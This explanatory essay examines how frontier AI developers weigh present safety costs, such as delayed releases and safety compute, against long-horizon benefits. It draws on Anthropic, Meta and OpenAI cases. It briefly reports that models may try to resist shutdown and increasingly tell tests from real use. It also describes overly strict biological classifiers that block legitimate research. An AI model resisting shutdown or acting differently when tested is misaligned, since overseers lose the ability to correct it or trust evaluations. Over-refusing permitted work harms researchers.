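# How AI companies and their employees weigh the costs of safety today against benefits years away

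## What firms and staff give up, and what safety they expect in return

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Suppose one of them has finished a new model. It could start selling the model today, or it could spend three more months testing whether the model helps people build weapons, breaks into computer systems or escapes its operators' control. The delay would cost the company revenue now but somewhat reduce the chance of a catastrophe that might happen years later. Whatever a company or its staff give up now for safety is a present safety cost, and the lower chance of serious harm years later is the long-horizon safety benefit.

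Several groups influence such a decision. Executives set the release date, and the board can overrule or dismiss them. Investors supply the money and expect a return. Researchers run the tests, and if they dislike the outcome, they can argue, refuse or leave.

### Who bears the cost

Lost revenue falls first on shareholders. Anthropic took in $11.6 billion from April to June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build*, which drew on the company's IPO prospectus. Delaying one model by three months would lose the company less than a full quarter's revenue, since customers would keep using the older ones. But the delay could also weaken its market position. Most of the revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and many of the largest have no long-term contract, according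 to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). They can move quickly to a rival's better model and may not come back.

Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense, accounting for $7.33 billion of the $12.65 billion it spent on operations in 2025, The Korea Times reported. Safety compute, the computing power a developer assigns to safety research, cannot at the same time train the next model or answer customers' requests. This leaves less computing power for capability research (work meant to make models more able rather than safer) and later reduces sales. A delay also saves little on chips, because Anthropic has committed to $417 billion of computing and infrastructure since the end of 2025 and must make many of those payments whether or not it uses the capacity.

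Employees can lose salary, career prospects and equity when they put safety first. Someone who resigns over safety loses unvested equity, the shares or options that staff forfeit if they leave before a set date. Someone who stays and objects may lose a promotion or a place on an important project. Delays for safety can also lower the share price, reducing the value of the shares that staff hold.

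Investors can have conflicting interests in a delay. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both also rent it computing power, resell its models and compete with it. A delay would hurt them as shareholders and resellers but help them as competitors. A long delay for safety could also threaten the company's survival by slowing its growth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said of buying chips years ahead that "you go bankrupt" if growth arrives a year later than planned.

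### When a cost is worth accepting

A simple acceptance condition, of the sort that economists apply to any precaution, is:

C < d × V × k × f

Here C is the present cost of safety. The precaution lowers the probability of catastrophe by d, and V is what the decision-maker would lose in a catastrophe, so the precaution prevents a loss of d × V on average. Rivals may undo part of this reduction in risk, and k is the share that remains. The discount factor f converts a future loss into money today.

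k depends on replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do the work that a person or firm declines. k is close to one if no rival is within a year of the same capability, and close to zero if a rival releases an equally dangerous model in the same week, because three months of testing at the first firm then protect hardly anyone. k could even be negative if the delay puts a less careful company in the lead, which is the main worry about a unilateral slowdown, a delay or pause by one developer without any promise from its rivals.

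Discounting accounts for the return that money available now can earn. A company that can earn 10% a year elsewhere values a dollar received in ten years at 1/1.1¹⁰, or about 39 cents.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the condition works, except for the firm's value. That is based on the price at which Anthropic sold its shares in November 2026, which implied a value of about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Suppose the three months of testing cost $3 billion and cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, but rivals undo half of that reduction. Suppose also that the harm would come in ten years. A firm that counts only its own value expects the testing to save it $1.5 billion, which falls to $0.75 billion after allowing for rivals and $0.29 billion after discounting. This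 is less than the testing costs, so the firm refuses. A government that counts a loss of $100 trillion to society expects a benefit of about $19 billion from the same testing, after the same adjustments, and would accept.

| Who decides | V | d (percentage points) | k | f | Gain | At a cost of $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $1.5 trillion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | $0.29 billion | Refuses |
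| Firm, with no rivals and no discounting | $1.5 trillion | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | $1.5 billion | Refuses |
| Government | $100 trillion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.39 | $19 billion | Accepts |
| Government, if testing achieves a tenth as much | $100 trillion | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.39 | $1.9 billion | Refuses |

The second row matters most for what follows. Impatience and rivals both shrink the firm's gain, but the firm would refuse even without them, because it bears so little of the loss. With the original values of k and f, the firm would accept only if V reached about $15.6 trillion, which would mean counting roughly a seventh of everybody else's loss in addition to its own value. The last row shows that more testing is not always right, because a precaution that achieves too little is a net loss for society too.

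Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, the invented loss of $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths, far short of human extinction, and a person should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per head, to avoid a 1% risk of dying. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In the published chapter, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk can be justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

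*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a larger sum. Its imaginary planner, who discounts at 3% a year, would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to escape the risk, even on AI researcher Yann LeCun's very low estimate of it. This assumes the payment would remove the risk completely, which no real programme can do, and Jones's figure also depends on how well the spending works. Both calculations make a strong case that society's V is enormous, but they provide much less information about d. A high V also doesn't require longtermism, the school of thought that gives great moral weight to the distant future. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

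### Harm to outsiders as a market failure

The gap between the firm's V and society's is an externality, a cost that one party's decision imposes on others who have no say in it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, treat it as a market failure. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread over many people, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source. Many of the possible harms from AI would also fall on people who are neither the developer nor its customers. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious one. Bengio and colleagues argue only that market dynamics may create these incentives, which leaves open how any given company behaves.

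*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models the externality for companies that risk a security breach by deploying AI. If a breach has probability p and costs the company L, and outsiders lose a further e × L, the expected damage to everyone is (1 + e) × p × L. The company weighs only p × L, so in the model it deploys at least as much AI as is best for society, and sometimes more. In the invented example above, e would be about 66. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that frontier developers keep the gains from development but leave the cost of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release and scale.

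Courts could in principle close the gap by making the developer pay for all the harm it causes. But responsibility for an AI accident may be hard to establish because it is spread over developers, application builders and users. A company also cannot pay more than it has. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimated that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one firm, and thought a bill that size could bankrupt several AI start-ups. Anthropic could now pay such a bill, since it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Hindustan Times. That would still cover only about 0.1% of a $100 trillion loss.

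Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, had expected firms' limited assets to be the main problem but concluded they were not. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. He thinks the race for market share and the fear of falling behind matter more to them. Safety research poses another problem because a developer that pays for a new method cannot easily stop rivals from using it. Copying makes everyone safer, but it gives each developer a reason to wait for another to go first.

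Even when the victims of accidents are customers, a developer may not recover what it spends on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a developer that first decides how much to invest in safety and then bargains over fees with competing client companies, which bear the cost of accidents. Clients pay more for a safer model because it is worth more to them, but the developer gets only part of that added value, so it may invest less than would be best for the industry's profits. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. The shortfall would presumably be larger for catastrophes, because most victims would have paid the developer nothing.

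V can differ from the share price. Founders and directors may care about outsiders, and in a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, the law requires directors to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. How much weight outsiders receive depends on the particular people and decisions involved.

### The employee's version

For an employee, C consists of pay, equity and influence, and V can include both the employee's own life and whatever else the employee values on moral grounds. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $2 million of unvested equity by resigning in protest, and the resignation would cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of the reduction from the three months of testing. (These figures are invented too.) With k and f unchanged and a life worth $10 million, the researcher's gain in personal survival is worth about $19,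 which is too little for anyone to resign over. If the same researcher gives full moral weight to a $100 trillion loss, the gain is about $190 million and resigning is clearly right. Resigning alone therefore makes sense only for someone who acts on moral motives or expects the resignation to have an unusually large effect.

Personal survival counts for more when many people act together. If an industry-wide slowdown lowered the researcher's own chance of dying by one percentage point, it would be worth $100,000 to that researcher alone by Jones's valuation. One anonymous respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, observed that reckless development at every other AI company threatens each developer's employees. Such employees may show conditional willingness, meaning they would give something up only if others did too. They may be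 as sincere as those who act alone but think that k is tiny until others join.

Leaving a company can both add to and reduce a researcher's influence, which makes the decision harder. A researcher who leaves can speak in public but no longer attends the meetings where executives set release dates, and the replacement may care less about safety. Two people with the same fears and morals can therefore reach opposite decisions about staying.

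### Unknown and disputed inputs

Nobody has measured d. Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests do not reliably reveal dangerous capabilities, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its models might try to "resist shutdown", according to *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* in The Straits Times. To estimate d from such a warning, one would have to know how much a given precaution reduces the danger. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two of slower development could "greatly reduce the risk", but the passage quoted in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives no number.

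Beliefs about the total risk also differ widely. Trout cites Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades. LeCun's estimate is at the bottom of the range among experts. A high estimate of the total risk does not imply a high d, because a pessimist may think that disaster is likely and that three months of testing would do almost nothing to prevent it.

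Some safety work also pays for itself. Trout points out that a company whose models stop making up facts will win customers, whereas work against rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage over competitors. A company with a large safety budget may therefore be giving up rather little.

### Statements, promises and costs paid

Outsiders cannot observe d, k or the V that a decision-maker has in mind, so they have to infer willingness from what people say and do. A statement of willingness is the weakest of three grades of evidence, because it is easy to make and may please customers, recruits or regulators. In a September essay, Amodei called for pacing, which means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier AI development, usually across several developers. Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, later the same month. The release is compatible with the essay, since he was addressing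 the whole industry, but the essay alone cannot show what Anthropic would give up.

A promise is better evidence, because others can compare the company's later conduct with it and the company loses credibility if it backs out. On the day of the stock market listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". The company itself still decides when it has that confidence. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

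A cost actually paid is the strongest of the three kinds of evidence. A developer that freely gives up $3 billion for safety shows that it judged the benefit to be worth at least that much, whatever it believed about d. This inference holds only if the developer had a real choice and acted for safety. A company may also delay a release because it is short of chips or the product is unfinished, and its own explanation for the delay is no stronger evidence than its other statements. The inference also depends on the amount given up, which outsiders can seldom work out because they would need to know what the company would have earned by going ahead.

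## Delayed and restricted releases at Anthropic and Meta

When a developer withholds a finished model from customers, outsiders can at least estimate how long the delay lasted. Anthropic withheld the first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 and the far more powerful Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, says his company also delayed a model in 2026.

### The first Claude, 2022

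Anthropic finished training Claude in the summer of 2022, when the company was about a year old and had roughly 50 staff. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile in TIME, Amodei thought the chatbot was far more powerful than anything he had seen and worried about the consequences of releasing it, so he kept it inside the company for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a similar product, which set off a rush of investment across the industry. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

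Amodei said his main worry was that a release would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. He gave the same reason in February 2026 on *WTF Is*, a podcast hosted by Nikhil Kamath. According to NDTV, he said an early launch could have pushed other companies to release their own models without proper safety checks. Both accounts are Amodei's own recollections of his decision, and the earlier one dates from almost two years afterwards, when a reputation for caution was already valuable to Anthropic. Perrigo does not say in the profile which tests Anthropic ran in the extra months, or what result would have persuaded Amodei to release the model.

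The description of the decision as a "one-off" seems to come from the podcast, where Amodei spoke of a "one-time overhang". In AI jargon, an overhang is a capability that exists but that hardly anyone uses yet. In the summer of 2022, only a few laboratories knew what chatbots could do, until ChatGPT showed the public. On this reading, the phrase describes circumstances that could not recur, and it doesn't rule out holding back another model for other reasons, as Anthropic did four years later.

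Anthropic released Claude six to nine months after training ended, but only about the first three months of that delay clearly count as a sacrifice made to avoid a race. Once ChatGPT was out, holding Claude back could no longer prevent one. Anthropic may have spent the remaining months on further testing, ordinary product work or finding enough computing power to serve customers.

Perrigo writes that the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but shows no calculation. Amodei said on the podcast that Anthropic lost the lead in the consumer market because of it. Both judgments benefit from hindsight. Nobody in the summer of 2022 knew how many people would want a chatbot, and Amodei has told Fortune that when Anthropic started, its founders had no idea how it would make money. The expected value of the opportunity he gave up was therefore probably much smaller at the time than ChatGPT's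 success later suggested.

Anthropic's circumstances also made waiting easier. It had no established sales to lose and much smaller commitments to pay for computing power than it later took on. Some of its earliest money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. That movement took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most people did, and shareholders like these probably gave more weight to harm outside the company than ordinary investors would have, which means a larger V in the acceptance condition.

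The benefit is harder to find, because OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a comparable product, within about three months. The delay can therefore have postponed the race by only a few months, and k, the share of the benefit that survives what rivals do, was small. Some people in the AI safety community suspect that OpenAI's staff had already heard about Claude or seen it demonstrated, and that this hastened ChatGPT's release. This is a guess, but if it is right, withholding Claude from the public achieved even less. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

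Commercial caution might explain a few more weeks of testing, but not Anthropic's decision to forgo the launch because competitors might respond to it. A start-up that wanted customers above all had a strong reason to be first with a product its own team found astonishing. The delay may still have helped the business. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that early business customers wanted predictable models, so extra testing may have improved the product. The delay also earned Anthropic credibility among people who worry about AI, some of whom were potential recruits and funders.

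### From following the leaders to a "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders at first had doubts about doing capability research at all. According to *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), the company then adopted a strategy of staying near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before writing the letter.

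People disagree about how firm the middle position ever was. Several people who talked to Anthropic's leaders in the early years believed afterward that the company would build powerful models for research but release only second-best ones. Others in the same circles say they never heard of such a policy, and the company's published rules are consistent with both accounts. In any case, Anthropic was no longer releasing only second-best models by March 2024, when it released Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as by some measures the most capable AI system available to the public.

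Amodei compares the 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. AI companies that wait lose customers to those that take risks, so they all hurry. He wants a "race to the top" to change these incentives. Anthropic first commits to a safety practice, such as its Responsible Scaling Policy, which publicly sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. If Anthropic still does well in the market, its competitors come under pressure to match the practice, and governments can eventually make it law.

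This gives Anthropic a reason to lead. In October 2026 Amodei replied to criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the full reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier. That may be because large customers will not compare the safeguards of a model that is too weak for their purposes, and because a market leader probably gets more attention from governments. Amodei had also told Perrigo that finding out how dangerous AI is requires building and studying powerful systems.

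For someone who believes in the race to the top, delaying a release loses the company influence over rivals as well as money, and losing that influence means losing some future safety. A delay therefore has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile. Zarkesh saw this reasoning inside the company and was disturbed by how hard it seemed to be to justify any decision that risked falling behind.

The argument depends on three beliefs: somebody will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, and competitors copy good practice. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach considers the third the most important to the argument.

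If every AI developer assumes that somebody else will build powerful AI anyway, all of them continue, including any that would rather stop, and the prediction helps make itself true. The assumption looks plausible for any single company, since Amodei wrote in November 2026 that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. NDTV's *The Insider's Warning*, an opinion piece, recalls that Geoffrey Hinton consoled himself about his life's work by thinking that somebody else would have done it, and argues that the companies have turned this excuse into a business model. The assumption also leaves out timing. Some of the critics Perrigo cites think that Anthropic's own frontier models add to the competitive pressure, in which case powerful AI would still arrive without Anthropic, but later.

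Some evidence, including the delays described here, supports Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals. But Zarkesh, who credits the staff with altruism and Amodei with real care for the world, argues that people who trust their own company more than its rivals find it easier to compromise on safety to stay ahead. In Zarkesh's view, they also have an incentive to think badly of those rivals, especially OpenAI, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported.

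Calvin criticized Anthropic's conduct and objected, among other things, to a draft bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would have overridden parts of state AI law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is more careful than all its rivals but still not careful enough.

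After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies. Dubach argues in a later version of *Two Anthropics* that all three companies faced the same pressure from regulators and might have written such policies without Anthropic's example. A written policy is also easy to copy. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.4-Cyber in April 2026 is better evidence of copying, since it came shortly after Anthropic restricted Mythos and meant giving up some sales. But OpenAI may have restricted its model because it faced the same danger. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh doubts that example alone can work, arguing that Anthropic's standards have little effect on laboratories that do not trust it or talk to it.

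A commercial motive is especially hard to rule out here because the strategy assumes that safety and profit go together. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, concludes more harshly that "responsible AI company" was always a market position. When an action serves both safety and profit, nobody can tell from it which one the company was pursuing. The company's choices are more informative when the two diverge, as they seemed to when Anthropic had a better model than its rivals and did not put it on general sale.

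### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic had models of what it calls the Mythos class by February 2026. The public learned of them through a leak around the end of March, which Mowshowitz covered in *AI #162*. In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not sell it to the public because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting zero-days, which are security flaws unknown to a program's makers. Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos* that if Anthropic had sold it to the public, anyone with a credit card could have used it to attack every major operating system and browser.

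Instead Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to selected organisations, mainly cybersecurity firms, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. By May a few dozen organisations were testing it, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*. Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. When Amodei explains the decision in his reply to Calvin, he does not mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and elect some of its directors, so the reply does not show what they advised.

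Amodei counts the delay from February to June. Some of that time would have passed anyway, because developers normally test a new model for some weeks before selling it. The part that was clearly a restriction began with the announcement in April and lasted about two months.

He put no figure on the revenue, saying only that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that the company likely sacrificed much of a lead of several months. If American developers are seldom more than a few months apart, the restriction may have used up most of the advantage that Mythos gave Anthropic. The company still released another model, Claude Opus 4.7, in April, which Mowshowitz in *AI #164* took to be the most advanced then on public sale. Anthropic brought in $11.6 billion from April to June. It gave up the extra revenue that Mythos would have added and any customers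 it might have won from rivals while it was ahead.

According to Amodei, many companies used the time to secure their systems before models with such skills became widely available. But an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #165* that the group came from an online forum. Access by one group is much less dangerous than access by everybody, but it reduced the protection that the restriction was meant to provide.

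Several commercial motives could have led to the same restriction. If criminals had used Mythos to break into banks and hospitals that spring, the victims would have included Anthropic's own customers, and the public would have known that Anthropic had sold the tool. Mythos also made Anthropic useful to the Trump administration during a bitter dispute between them, and Mowshowitz partly credits the model for the improvement in relations in April. A very large model needs more computing power for each answer, so a company short of chips has a reason to ration it. In May, Mint's columnist described Amodei as eager for the model to reach the public, which suggests that he saw drawbacks to waiting.

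Anthropic could have had these motives and still made a real sacrifice. Mowshowitz took Anthropic's word for the danger, but argued that a false alarm would quickly have backfired because so many large technology firms were involved. Still, the motives make the case weaker evidence of how companies would treat harms that are years away. The danger from Mythos was immediate, and Anthropic could demonstrate it by pointing to the flaws the model had found. In the acceptance condition, the discount factor f was close to one, d was much easier to estimate than usual, and an unusually large share of the loss would have fallen on Anthropic. A profit-seeking firm might accept a delay under those conditions but refuse the same delay when the harm is ten years away and would mostly fall on strangers.

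Anthropic's biological safeguards cost less at any one time but have no end date. The company runs classifiers, programs that block requests likely to help someone make a biological weapon, and sets them so strictly that they also block legitimate research. Amodei, a biologist by training, told Calvin that biologists joke about the restrictions and that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The safeguards keep losing Anthropic business in a market it wants, with little obvious commercial return beyond avoiding a disaster linked to its name.

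On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it was putting the general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in such a close race. He said that no incident had prompted it, and used the delay to argue for a legal limit on how fast AI may build its own successors.

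Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. The blog still argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus listed safety measures among the factors that could slow Anthropic relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

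Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. The company had also released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so it had new products to sell during the delay. Rivals kept releasing models too, including four frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests that k was again low.

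### Meta's delay and Zuckerberg's conclusion

In September 2026, three days after Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, Zuckerberg implied that this was unnecessary. He mentioned that Meta had delayed the launch of a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His point seems to be that companies already hold models back when they find something wrong, so nobody needs to coordinate them.

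This argument has some support. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, so three leading American developers had each held back a model in 2026 without any agreement between them. But a company can be expected to do this only when it has noticed the problem and would itself suffer from ignoring it. The externality lies in the remaining cases, where the harm comes late or falls on outsiders, and a company's delay over a known fault is weak evidence of how it would act in those. Amodei had drawn the opposite conclusion, treating Anthropic's delays as a reason to make every developer slow down.

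How much Meta gave up depends on the length of the delay and how good the model was. Its Muse models were not leading the market. Mowshowitz found Muse Spark, released in April, merely okay, and wrote in *AI #191* that Muse Wonder, which was out by October, had "proven to have been oversold". It is unclear whether Muse Wonder was the model Zuckerberg had in mind. A developer without a leading model loses fewer customers by waiting than Anthropic did with Mythos, and may want the extra time to improve its product anyway. Security problems are also bad for business, particularly for a company with billions of users. Commercial reasons alone could therefore explain Meta's choice, and the main evidence that safety played a larger part is Zuckerberg's own description of the motive.

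### The Pentagon's terms

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over how the military could use Claude, though the dispute did not delay any model. The Pentagon, which had a $200 million contract with the company, wanted Claude available for "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance of Americans. Officials then threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law normally reserved for national emergencies, according to the company profile *Anthropic* (2026). They also declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that would bar companies with military contracts from using its products.

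Anthropic sued, and on 26 March a judge granted a preliminary injunction, an order that protects one side while a case continues. The lawsuit was still ongoing in May.

The contract was worth less than two days of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The designation threatened far more, because many large businesses also work for the military, and Amodei later wrote that the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future. He and his colleagues accepted this risk without knowing the outcome. Anthropic also gained commercially, with Claude climbing to second place in the App Store during the dispute, according to Founded's *Inside the $380 billion AI lab, hard decisions are discussed openly*. But a company interested only in money would hardly have risked its business with military contractors for publicity, so principle was probably a large part of the motive.

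The principle, however, was about what a government may do with AI that already exists. Surveillance would harm people as soon as it began. The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will risk a great deal for a limit they care about, but it did not slow the development of more powerful models. Slowing their own research to reduce a risk years away would be a different kind of sacrifice, because they could lose the lead they believe their influence depends on.

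## Computing power promised to safety research

A developer can also give up part of its lead, without delaying a release, by running safety research on chips that could have trained its next model or served customers. The computing power a company uses for safety research therefore measures its sacrifice more directly than its statements do.

A developer with idle chips gives up almost nothing by handing them to safety researchers. Anthropic is not in that position. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that the company has told investors that it runs its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. When demand exceeds capacity, the price of the chips probably understates the sacrifice, because the company expected to earn more from them than they cost.

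### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised it a large amount of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist of OpenAI, led the team with researcher Jan Leike. They had four years to find a way to control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human. OpenAI thought such systems might arrive before 2030, but none existed yet. Almost all of the benefit of the research therefore lay in the future, while OpenAI could have used the computing power to make money immediately.

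OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contained two versions of the promise. In the opening lines, OpenAI announced a new team and dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI called the new team its chief research bet but expected many other teams to contribute.

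The later wording lets OpenAI count chips that other teams use, so the Superalignment team could receive far less than 20% without the company breaking its promise. It is also unclear what the four years refer to. The South China Morning Post described the promise as 20% of the computing power secured over the next four years, which suggests that it included chips OpenAI had yet to buy. Read literally, "to date" limits the promise to computing power the company had secured by July 2023. Some people thought even this smaller amount was far more than anyone had expected.

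The team did not know how quickly it would get the chips either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year.

An invented example shows how much the amount promised depended on how the promise was read. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and doubled it every year. Over four years, the total would be 100 + 200 + 400 + 800 = 1,500 units.

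| Reading of the promise | Units for safety over four years | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything OpenAI has during the four years | 300 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 capacity in each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the July 2023 capacity in each year | 20 | 1.3% |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's promise, safety research would get fifteen times as much computing power as under the least generous. If OpenAI set aside 20% of its July 2023 capacity every year, safety's share of its computing power would still fall from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth, because the amount set aside would stay the same while the company's total capacity grew.

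### The refused requests

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

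Kahn's sources disagree about when the team's shortage of computing power began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman and never returned to work, which left the team without the only member influential enough to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If so, it had less to do with Sutskever's fall and more to do with ordinary competition for chips. Either way, the public pledge did little to protect the team, which had to compete for its share every quarter against projects that promised quicker returns.

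Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI within days of each other in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. When he resigned, Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied publicly to Leike, thanking him and writing that the company had to keep improving its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They also described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither deny the shortage nor say how much computing power safety research would get.

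Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented the company, but their account agrees with what Leike said publicly. OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 if it meant 20% of its July 2023 capacity in every year. The wording also allows a reading in which OpenAI could leave most of the computing power until the fourth year and count other teams' work, which would give it until July 2027. That reading is hard to believe after OpenAI dissolved the team it called its chief bet.

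OpenAI paid the team's salaries and gave the team some chips. But it benefited from the promise immediately, because the announcement also invited researchers to apply for jobs and presented the company as serious about safety. The larger costs would come later, and each quarter managers could weigh them again against other uses for the chips. Nobody outside OpenAI could see how much computing power the team received, so the company risked little by falling behind on its promise until employees began to talk.

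### Anthropic's 6% and the proposal of a third

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reported how the company had actually divided its computing power. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI carried out itself, the share was 12%. Anthropic called both figures conservative because if work advanced safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability work.

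The figure covers only one week, so a large training run could have lowered the share, or a large safety experiment could have raised it. Gan adds that the figure relies on best-effort labels. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also warned that computing power is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The figure is still better evidence of willingness than OpenAI's pledge because it describes chips already used. Anthropic produced the figure itself, but it plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such numbers.

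Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure from April to June 2026, and at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to Gan's reading of the company's accounts. If nearly all of that 73% was research, safety research's share works out to roughly 4% of Anthropic's computing power, which cost about $240 million a quarter, or 2% of revenue. The true cost could be lower, because the 73% also includes free users and the company's internal use of its models.

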